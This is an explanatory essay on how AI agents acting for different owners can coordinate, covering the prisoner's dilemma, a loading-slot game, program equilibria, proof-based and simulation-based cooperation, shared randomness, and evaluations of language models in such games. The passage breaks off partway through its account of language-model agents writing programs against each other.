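# Coordinating AI agents by deferring to jointly specified decision procedures

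## The coordination problem and two ways to solve it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. When several agents act for different owners, none controls what the others do, so their actions can clash. Coordination is the problem of making their choices fit together. Agents with different goals can approach it in two ways. In mutual simulation, an agent models the others closely enough to predict their actions and chooses its own to suit the prediction, while the others may be doing the same. In deference, the agents follow an arbitration procedure, which is a procedure they agreed to follow on the disputed matter before any of them knew what it would output.

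Both approaches draw on game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how the interacting choices of economic agents produce outcomes with respect to their preferences, including outcomes none of them intended. Two small games show how unintended outcomes come about.

One of the games concerns warehouse loading docks, where the problem already arises in practice. In *What Are the Use Cases for Agentic AI*, a post on the scheduling company Opendock's blog, Edwards (2026) reports that Opendock has let AI agents book, change and cancel dock appointments directly since June 2026. Oracle's *AI Agent*, a release note, describes an assistant that does much the same from plain-language requests. Edwards acknowledges that software does not yet decide which of two late trailers gets the door, so a person still has to.

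### The prisoner's dilemma

A game in this sense consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, based on everything the player cares about, including any concern for other players' welfare.

Suppose two delivery agents, A and B, each know of a road closure that will hold up the other's truck. Passing on the warning (cooperating) costs the sender 1 and gains the receiver 2. Keeping quiet (defecting) costs nothing. With a starting payoff of 1 each, the game looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

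| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, which means that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1.

This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*: a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. It is the only one in the game, since in each of the other three cells at least one player gains by switching to defection. Yet both players would prefer (2,2), so moving there from (1,1) is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off. An outcome can therefore be a Nash equilibrium even when a Pareto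 improvement on it exists.

Language models behave much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this game, with the same payoffs, and on three other social dilemmas (games in which each player does best by free-riding, but all would gain if all cooperated). Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without reasoning, almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is everyone defecting and 1 is everyone cooperating. The researchers then simulated a population in which better-scoring models spread at the expense of the rest. The more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, died out, and the average payoff fell to 0.02.

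The prompts told each model to maximize its own points, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would act under a more cooperative instruction. But they show that a capable model acting for one party easily finds the dominant action, and that competition between models worsens the outcome.

### The loading-slot game

Suppose A and B both want the nine o'clock slot at the same dock. Each can insist on it or yield. The slot is worth 3 to whichever company gets it, and a later slot is worth 1. If both insist, the warehouse turns both trucks away and each company gets 0. If both yield, both take later slots and the nine o'clock slot goes unused.

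| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

No action dominates here, because the best choice depends on the other agent. Going through the cells one at a time:

- A insists, B yields: A would drop from 3 to 1 by yielding, and B would drop from 1 to 0 by insisting. Neither wants to move, so this is a Nash equilibrium.
- A yields, B insists: the same argument applies with the names swapped, so this is one too.
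- Both insist: either agent would rise from 0 to 1 by yielding.
- Both yield: either agent would rise from 1 to 3 by insisting.

There is also an equilibrium in which the agents randomize. Let $p$ be the probability that B insists. Yielding gives A a payoff of 1 for certain. Insisting gives A an expected payoff of

$$0 \cdot p + 3(1-p) = 3(1-p).$$

A is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, which requires $3(1-p) = 1$, or $p = 2/3$. The game is symmetric, so A also insists with probability 2/3. In this *mixed* equilibrium, each agent expects a payoff of 1.

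That is a poor result. The agents clash with probability 4/9 and both yield with probability 1/9, so the slot is empty more often than not. Each agent has an expected payoff of 1, which it could have guaranteed by yielding. If a fair coin that both could see had decided who insists, each would have had an expected payoff of $(3+1)/2 = 2$.

The slot game is a close relative of *chicken*, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the usual version, two drivers who both swerve do better than one who swerves alone. Here, to keep the arithmetic simple, an agent that yields gets 1 either way. These games are hard because they are symmetric. Any argument A has for insisting is also available to B, and if both act on it, they crash. The only equilibrium that treats the two agents alike is the mixed one, and in expectation it gives them only half of what they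 could have had.

Something outside the payoffs has to distinguish the agents, such as which truck reached the gate first. But the rules "the first to arrive insists" and "the first to arrive yields" are equally stable, so the agents still have to settle on the same one.

Even agents with identical interests can face a version of this problem. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* gives the example of two software companies that each choose one of two technical standards. Their products need to be compatible, and both companies consider one standard twice as good as the other. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose the better standard, but also for both to choose the worse one, because neither company would gain by switching alone. Orthodox game theory gives no reason to prefer the better equilibrium, although the choice looks obvious to people.

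Tewolde and colleagues also tested language models on the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can hunt alone for a smaller reward. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to play the better equilibrium, where both hunt the stag. The slot game adds a conflict of interest, since each company prefers a different equilibrium.

The agents can miss a good outcome in both games, but for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, everybody can see the good outcome, (2,2), but each agent gains 1 by leaving it, so the agents need something that keeps them from leaving. The slot game has two good outcomes, and no agent wants to leave either one once they have reached it, but they have difficulty getting to the same one.

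Saying "I will cooperate" gives little assurance in the prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker does better by breaking its word. In the slot game, A can believably say "I will yield", because once B has heard this and plans to insist, A has no reason to go back on it. But each agent would rather be the one who announces "I will insist".

### Commitment

An agent makes a *commitment* when it announces a policy and ensures that it can't depart from it, or at least that it would lose something by doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent cooperation failures between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

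An unconditional commitment helps A in the slot game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the slot game, if A can show B that it has committed to insisting, B's best reply is to yield, and A gets 3. But if A commits to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, B defects and gets 3, and A gets 0.

A conditional commitment helps in the prisoner's dilemma. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a policy of cooperating if and only if the other agent has committed to the same policy. If both agents adopt it, each gets 2. If B switches to any other policy, A defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. This makes (2,2) stable without changing the payoffs. When the policies are computer programs that can read one another, this kind of stability is called program equilibrium.

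The policy works only if each agent can check what the other has committed to, and checking takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk also imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before seeing what the other did. A commitment race in the slot game can end the same way, with both agents locking in "insist" and getting 0.

### Logical uncertainty and updateless agents

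A diner with an itemized bill has all the information that determines the total, but doesn't know the total until they add it up. This is *logical uncertainty*: not knowing the result of a fully specified computation, for lack of time or ability to run it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss. Thought alone can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is even, but it can't reveal how the coin landed. Standard probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, because a fully coherent set of probabilities gives probability one to the output of any computation that finishes, as *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out. Real reasoners need approximations. *Logical Induction*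 contains an algorithm that learns to give about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of $\pi$ is a 7, but the algorithm is much too inefficient for practical use.

An *updateless agent* follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation, even if a different action now looks better. The idea comes from Wei Dai, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a threat. Alice warns Bob that she will come after him if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Pursuing him now would leave her worse off than letting it go, so an agent that weighs only present consequences would not pursue him. But Bob would not steal from someone who reliably carries out such threats. If theft from such people is rare enough, being one of them is worth the occasional loss, so an updateless Alice goes after him. She behaves as if she had already made every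 commitment she would have wanted to make. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the resolution to decide this way as itself a commitment.

### Two ways to settle the slot

Under mutual simulation, each agent has to know how the other decides. A uses B's source code, or a good description of how B makes decisions, to predict what B will do about the nine o'clock slot. If A predicts that B will yield, A insists and expects 3. If A predicts that B will insist, A yields and keeps 1. B does the same with a model of A. Since B's choice depends on what B predicts about A, an accurate model of B has to include B's model of A, which includes a model of B, and so on. At least one agent needs a way to cut this chain short, such as a default guess at some depth or a proof about what the other program must do. When both predictions are right, the agents reach one of the two equilibria where a single truck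 takes the slot, and the details of how each agent reasons determine which truck it is.

Under deference, A and B look for a computation that both are willing to follow. They might choose a program that reads the warehouse's public log, weighs how late each truck is and whether its load will spoil, and outputs the name of one company. Both adopt it for this slot before either has run it on this morning's log. The program and the log already fix the answer, but like the diner with the bill, the agents don't know it yet. An agent that gives even odds to the two names expects a payoff of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 2$. Once the program runs, the agent whose company it names insists and the other yields, whether or not either of them likes the answer. Each agent needs to know only the program and whether the other agent will follow it.

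## Coordinating by simulating the other agent

Mutual simulation seems circular, because an accurate model of B has to contain B's model of A. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem. They mostly study an idealized setting in which each agent can read the other's source code, and so knows as much about the other as possible.

### Program games

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then acts for its player. The two delivery companies, for example, might each submit a program that decides whether to pass on a warning. If A submits $p_A$ and B submits $p_B$, then A's payoff is

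$$u_A\big(p_A(p_B),\; p_B(p_A)\big),$$

where $p_A(p_B)$ is the action that A's program outputs after reading B's. The players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by replacing only its own program. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The idea relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also count model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as programs, as long as the other players can inspect them.

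Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs the players can get in a program equilibrium. The answer depends on each player's *minimax payoff*, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who makes the best possible reply to what they do. For player $i$, this is

$$\min_{s_{-i}} \; \max_{a_i} \; u_i(a_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies and $a_i$ for player $i$'s action. In the prisoner's dilemma, B hurts A most by defecting, and A's best reply then earns 1, so A's minimax payoff is 1. It is also 1 in the slot game, where A can always take a later slot.

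Tennenholtz's theorem covers programs that are sure to halt. It states that a program equilibrium can produce a given list of payoffs, one for each player, if and only if the list meets two conditions:

- The players could obtain these payoffs by each choosing a strategy, with any randomizing done independently.
- Each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

Game theorists call this a *folk theorem*, after an older result about repeated games. The conditions are enough because every player can submit a program that checks whether the others have submitted the expected programs. If they have, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player has not, the remaining programs hold that player to its minimax payoff.

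Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, since each player gets 2, but so do many other outcomes. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only 60% of the time. A then expects $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 0 = 1.2$ and B expects $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 3 = 2.4$. B gets twice as much as A, but A still gets more than 1, so some pair of programs makes this outcome stable.

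In the slot game, the theorem covers both outcomes in which one truck takes the nine o'clock slot. It doesn't cover the expected payoff of 2 each that a fair coin flip between them would give, because the agents can't achieve this by randomizing independently. If each agent independently insists with probability $p$, each expects $3p(1-p) + (1-p)$, which is at most $4/3$, at $p = 1/3$.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

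In the prisoner's dilemma, the program in this proof cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. This implements the policy of cooperating only with an agent that has made the same commitment. Mutual cooperation is then a program equilibrium, because a player that submits any other program gets at most 1 instead of 2.

However, a trivial rewrite breaks it. Suppose A's programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", while B's writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each company gets 1. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview by Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space would have the same effect.

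The programmers therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. That is easy if they can talk, but much harder if they write their programs at different times or the programs do more than play one small game. A program could include a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to write the list in advance.

Looser text checks are easy to cheat. Oesterheld told Filan about a programming tournament around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

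### Cooperating on proof

The agents care about what the other program does, not the exact text of its source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore studies FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev had come up with the idea in unpublished work. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can express claims about what programs output. As long as those axioms prove only true claims, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

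It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other. A cooperates only if it can prove that B cooperates, and B cooperates only if it can prove that A does, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. Write $\vdash P$ for "the axioms prove $P$" and $\Box P$ for the claim that a proof of $P$ exists. The theorem is

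$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

In words, if the axioms prove that $P$ is true if it has a proof, then they prove $P$ itself. The axioms meet this condition only for particular claims, because they can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true, even though that may seem obvious.

"Both FairBots cooperate" is such a claim:

1. Suppose a proof of it exists.
2. The proof establishes that B's program cooperates, so A's program finds what it is searching for and cooperates.
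3. The proof also establishes that A's program cooperates, so B's program cooperates too.
4. Hence, if the claim has a proof, it is true. This follows from the two programs' code alone, so the axioms prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms also prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The logic doesn't depend on cooperation being the better action. If two programs each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected if they found one and cooperated otherwise, they would defect against each other for the same reason. So the designer has to make the program search for a proof of the outcome the players want.

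An unlimited search may never end, so FairBot as described isn't a program anyone could run. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the theory of length-limited search in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they don't have to use exactly the same axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, while FairBot and other PrudentBots pass it.

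It is less clear whether exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. Barasz and colleagues argue that the world is full of things that "cooperate" whatever anyone does, such as a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse, and that people rightly feel no duty to repay them. Oesterheld replied in Filan's interview that an apparently unconditional cooperator may be part of a strategy. The program's author could have chosen at random between submitting it and submitting one that checks how the opponent treats unconditional cooperators. Against such an author, exploiting unconditional cooperators can backfire.

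The bigger obstacle is finding the proofs at all. Barasz and colleagues concede that even the length-limited programs may take intractably long to run. If the other agent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program can also predict another program's output by running it. The obvious design is for A's program to run B's program, with A's program as the input, and copy the result. But if B's program does the same, it runs A's program, which runs B's again, and neither ever returns an answer.

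Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds a small chance of cooperating without looking. The program has two rules, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that its author picks:

- With probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate at once.
- Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its input, and do whatever it does.

When two copies meet, A's program probably simulates B's, which probably simulates A's again, and so on. Each run has a probability $\varepsilon$ of stopping without starting another simulation, so the chain reaches at least $k$ simulations with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. This shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ simulations. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average is 9, and a chain of 50 or more has a probability of about 0.5%.

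The last program in the chain stops because it cooperates at once. The program that ran it copies that action, and so does every program further up. Both agents therefore cooperate every time, and each gets 2. The design resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

For this to be a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another program. Suppose A keeps Oesterheld's program and B submits one that always defects. With probability $\varepsilon$, A's program cooperates without looking and B gets 3. Otherwise A's program simulates B's, sees it defect and defects too, which leaves B with 1. B therefore expects

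$$3\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

Cooperating would have earned 2, so constant defection doesn't pay as long as $1 + 2\varepsilon \le 2$, which means $\varepsilon \le 1/2$.

B could also try defecting only some of the time. Let $x$ be the probability that B's program cooperates. A's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x$. Cooperating costs B 1, and A's cooperation is worth 2 to B, so B expects

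$$1 - x + 2\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x\big) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)x.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, this rises with $x$, and B does best by always cooperating. B can't write a program that cooperates in simulation and defects in reality, because the program receives the same input in both cases.

The limit on $\varepsilon$ depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In this game, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 2/3.

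The same note shows that agents can cooperate without submitting the same design. If A submits Oesterheld's program and B submits FairBot, both cooperate. The code of Oesterheld's program makes it easy to prove that it will cooperate if FairBot does, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate, much as it does for two FairBots. PrudentBot also cooperates with both programs, provided its test allows for the small chance that Oesterheld's program cooperates with a defector. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of the three.

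The main strength of mutual simulation is that the two companies don't have to agree on a text, a judge or a rule for settling disputes, or use a mediator (a third party that acts for both). Each can write its program alone, without knowing who the other side will be, and still get the cooperative outcome if the other program responds to cooperation. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can prove anything about, such as neural networks, because it only has to run them. The drawback is that a small $\varepsilon$ leads to long chains of simulations, which take longer to run.

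### More than two players

With two players, each run starts at most one other, so the simulations form a single chain. With three players, the natural extension is for each player to simulate both of the others and cooperate only if both cooperate. Each simulation may then start two more, so the simulations form a tree.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out when such a tree stops growing in the three-player case. The extension to $n$ players below is this text's own calculation. Each run simulates all $n-1$ other programs with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates none. So on average it starts

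$$m = (n-1)(1-\varepsilon)$$

new runs. There are $m$ runs on average one level down, $m^2$ two levels down, and $m^k$ at level $k$. If $m$ is greater than 1, these numbers grow without limit, and there is a real chance that the process never ends. Keeping $m$ at 1 or below requires

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{n-2}{n-1}.$$

With 3 players, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 1/2. With 101 players, it has to be at least 0.99.

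A smaller $\varepsilon$ fails badly. Take 3 players and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each run starts 1.8 others on average, which makes about 357 runs at the tenth level. Let $h$ be the probability that a program ever finishes. It finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so

$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2.$$

The solution that applies is $h = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon) = 1/9$. In the other eight cases out of nine, the program never outputs an action.

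A large $\varepsilon$ weakens the response to defectors. With $\varepsilon = 0.99$, each program ignores the others 99% of the time. If one of 101 players always defects, each of the other hundred has a 1% chance of looking and then defecting in response, so on average one does. In general, the expected number of responses is $(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)$, the same $m$ that must be at most 1 for the programs to halt. A defector can therefore expect at most one response, however large the group. One response is enough to make defection unprofitable if the defector loses at least as much from one other player's defection as it gained from its own, but not if several players have to respond together.

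In some games the programs can avoid the tree by simulating only one other player, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player either contributes 1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2. If each program copies the player it simulated, cooperation is an equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because defecting in response punishes everyone at once.

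But a program sometimes has to simulate more than one of the other players. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only punish, by moving 3 from one of them to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's and sees it defect. Player 2's program may have defected first, or it may have been responding to a defection it saw when it simulated player 3's. To find out which, player 1's program has to simulate player 3's as well. Otherwise it might punish the wrong player and reward the culprit.

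### A shared random sequence

The tree grows out of control because each run decides independently whether to stop. To make all the runs stop together, Cooper and colleagues give every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, called *shared randomness*.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. Here the fourth number, 0.04, is the first below 0.1, so the count $T$ is 3.
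2. If $T$ is 0, it plays its opening move and stops.
3. Otherwise it works out what would have happened in $T$ earlier rounds. For round 1, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with the first three numbers removed. That list starts with 0.04, so every program finds a count of 0 and plays its opening move.
4. For round 2, it removes only the first two numbers. Every program now finds a count of 1, works out round 1 for itself and then acts. For round 3, it removes only the first number, and every program finds a count of 2.
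5. It now has a record of what everyone did in three imaginary rounds. It applies its policy, such as "cooperate unless somebody has defected", to that record, and the result is its real action.

Each simulation gets a shorter list than the program that started it, and all simulations stop at the same number, 0.04. The tree is therefore at most $T$ levels deep, however many players there are.

In effect, the programs play a repeated game that ends after each round with probability $\varepsilon$. Only the last round is real, and the earlier ones are simulated. A program can't defect only in the real round, because the input it gets in a simulation could just as well have been the real one. The record covers every player in every round, so a policy can identify who defected first and therefore whom to punish.

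Many branches of the tree run the same programs on the same list. If the programs have small values of $\varepsilon$ and repeat this work each time, their expected running time is infinite, even though they are certain to halt. But there are only $n$ different simulations per round, so a program can store each result and reuse it. The expected time is then finite and grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, as long as the policies themselves are quick to compute. With 101 players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 99 imaginary rounds on average and about 10,000 different simulations.

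Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, provided each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. This range is wider than in Tennenholtz's theorem because the players can also use the shared numbers as a coin flip. In the slot game, they can use the flip to choose who insists, which gives each company an expected payoff of 2 instead of 4/3.

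Each program also has a private list of random numbers, and the theorem has the awkward condition that the others' policies may have to punish a program for using its list. A program that did so might act differently in reality than in simulation. For example, guards would struggle to stop a thief who picks one of twenty targets at random unless they could predict the pick. But Filan objected to Oesterheld that a player could reasonably think its private random numbers were its own business, and might not expect to be punished for using them.

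### Without a shared sequence

The same program can run without shared randomness if each player's program passes its own private list to the simulations it starts. It still halts, but A's program and B's program now simulate different histories. A's program may simulate player C defecting and punish C, while B's simulates everyone cooperating, so it carries on as normal.

Cooper and colleagues show the consequences with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. The rules are as follows:

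- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate runs off with 14, and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split whatever the third does, and after the fee everyone gets 9.
- One pirate can't enforce anything alone. If somebody defects and only one pirate hires a lawyer, the defector still gets away with 14.

With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because if one defects, both of the others see it in the same imaginary round and both hire the lawyer.

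Without shared randomness, suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, and each of the other programs' simulations shows a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other's simulations and of what pirate 1 actually does. If the others hire a lawyer whenever their simulations show a defection, they both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1's expected payoff is then about 11.19 when defecting and 9.44 when cooperating, for an average of 10.75, which is more than the 10 from steady cooperation. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring a lawyer, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

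Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that use one another's code only by running it can make full cooperation stable in this game. The proof assumes that the programs don't punish a defector by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's copy-matching programs can make full cooperation stable because they all compare texts and get the same result. So in games like this one, programs without shared randomness can reach the full range of equilibria or work regardless of how the others' code is written, but they can't do both by simulation alone.

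This doesn't affect every game. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, a folk theorem holds even with private lists. The warning game has this structure, since a warning adds 2 to the receiver's payoff and subtracts 1 from the sender's, whatever else happens. The slot game doesn't, because the value of insisting depends on whether the other agent yields. So agents that exchange favors can do without shared randomness, but agents that compete for the same thing, or that can punish only as a group, may need it.

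### What the agents must have in common

The agents have to agree on how to get their shared random numbers. Filan pointed out to Oesterheld that there are many public sources, and that it isn't obvious which one to use or how to turn it into a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the design. Some mismatches do little harm. For example, if the players choose slightly different values of $\varepsilon$, their programs still halt, though the correspondence with a repeated game is no longer exact. But if they use different sources, they are in the same situation as the pirates with private lists.

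The players can build a shared source of randomness themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random bit string in its program, and that the programs combine these strings. A bit of the combined string is 1 if an odd number of the players' strings have a 1 in that position. If at least one player chose its string at random, independently of the rest, the combined string is random too, so no single player can rig it.

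A finite string allows only a finite number of imaginary rounds. A program in the last possible round would have proof that it wasn't in a simulation, and could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect this to matter less as the strings get longer. But the players still have to agree on the length of the strings and how to combine them before anyone knows the result, which is very like adopting an arbitration procedure for this one purpose.

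The agents also have to know each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model agents with less information, where each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. If the distribution always assigns probability 1 to the right program, the result is an ordinary program game. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, each player is in effect choosing an action in the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Real agents are usually between these extremes. For instance, one might be able to query the other without seeing its weights, or know only which company built it. Researchers have also begun to put language models into program games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

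### Choosing among equilibria

Even agents that can read each other's code perfectly may fail to settle on the same outcome. The folk theorems show that a great many outcomes can be stable, but not which one the players will reach. Oesterheld expressed "very mixed feelings" about these results to Filan, because many of the stable outcomes are very bad for some of the players.

This problem is easier to see in the slot game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target. Suppose both companies use the natural adaptation of Oesterheld's program, which insists with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program and makes the best reply. The simulations form a chain that ends with a program that insists. The one above it yields, the next one up insists, and so on, so a program's real action depends on whether its chain had an even or an odd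 number of simulations. With a small $\varepsilon$, each program insists about half the time, independently of the other because their chains are separate. They therefore clash about a quarter of the time, and each company's expected payoff is only about 1.2.

These two programs aren't in equilibrium either. If B replaces its program with one that always insists, A's program will simulate it and yield with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, B's expected payoff is then $0.9 \cdot 3 = 2.7$.

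Barasz and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with other games. The natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem without providing a way to solve it. Barasz and colleagues add that it is even harder to imagine three agents that can read each other's code agreeing on how to divide a prize if they lose it unless a majority accepts the split.

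## How well agents read and simulate each other in practice

The theory of program games assumes that a program can predict what another program will do. Programmers tested this in 2013 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong, in which each program received its opponent's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

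Luck explains part of this, since two other entries had higher average scores than the winner when a reader reran the tournament 100 times. But neither got its higher average by cooperating with programs it understood. One cooperated only with the unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else, so that programs trying to simulate it twice would exceed the ten-second limit. The other simulated its opponents but never cooperated with any of them in the original run.

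In a follow-up tournament in 2014, programs couldn't read each other's code, but they had a built-in command for running their opponent. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. The most successful ones simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated throughout and tied. But the programmer who wrote one of the two winning programs thought that plain tit for tat, which only looks at past moves, would have done about as well.

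### Language models as readers of code

The 2013 entrants had to program any code analysis by hand, whereas a language model can read the code directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well models do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library and gave each model the code of one strategy at a time. The model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the correct answer by running the strategy.

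A model could identify a strategy called "Tit For Tat" from its name alone, so the researchers also prepared two disguised versions of the code. In the masked version, they removed all comments and replaced the strategy names. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name in the program, including variable and function names, with meaningless strings. The table gives the accuracy of six of the twelve models. All six reasoned step by step, either by design or because they were prompted to.

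| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step made a large difference. Without it, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code fell from 79.7% to 40.2%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

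The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that use random numbers. This is a problem for mutual simulation because the programs that simulate each other need randomness to make sure they halt.

Whether an accuracy of 84% is good enough depends on the payoffs. Take the warning game, where cooperating costs an agent 1 and the other agent's cooperation is worth 2. Suppose that A cooperates if it predicts that B will, and that its prediction is right with probability $q$. If B cooperates, A does so with probability $q$. If B defects, A cooperates only by mistake, with probability $1-q$. Cooperating therefore pays for B if

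$$2\big(q - (1-q)\big) \ge 1,$$

which means $q \ge 3/4$. An accuracy of 84% would be enough for these two agents. But if ten agents each had to be read correctly, and the errors were independent, all ten predictions would be right only about 17% of the time.

The test is also easier than the problem real agents face. Its opponent always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is trying to predict the model.

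### What agents write when their code is visible

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's code while they played.

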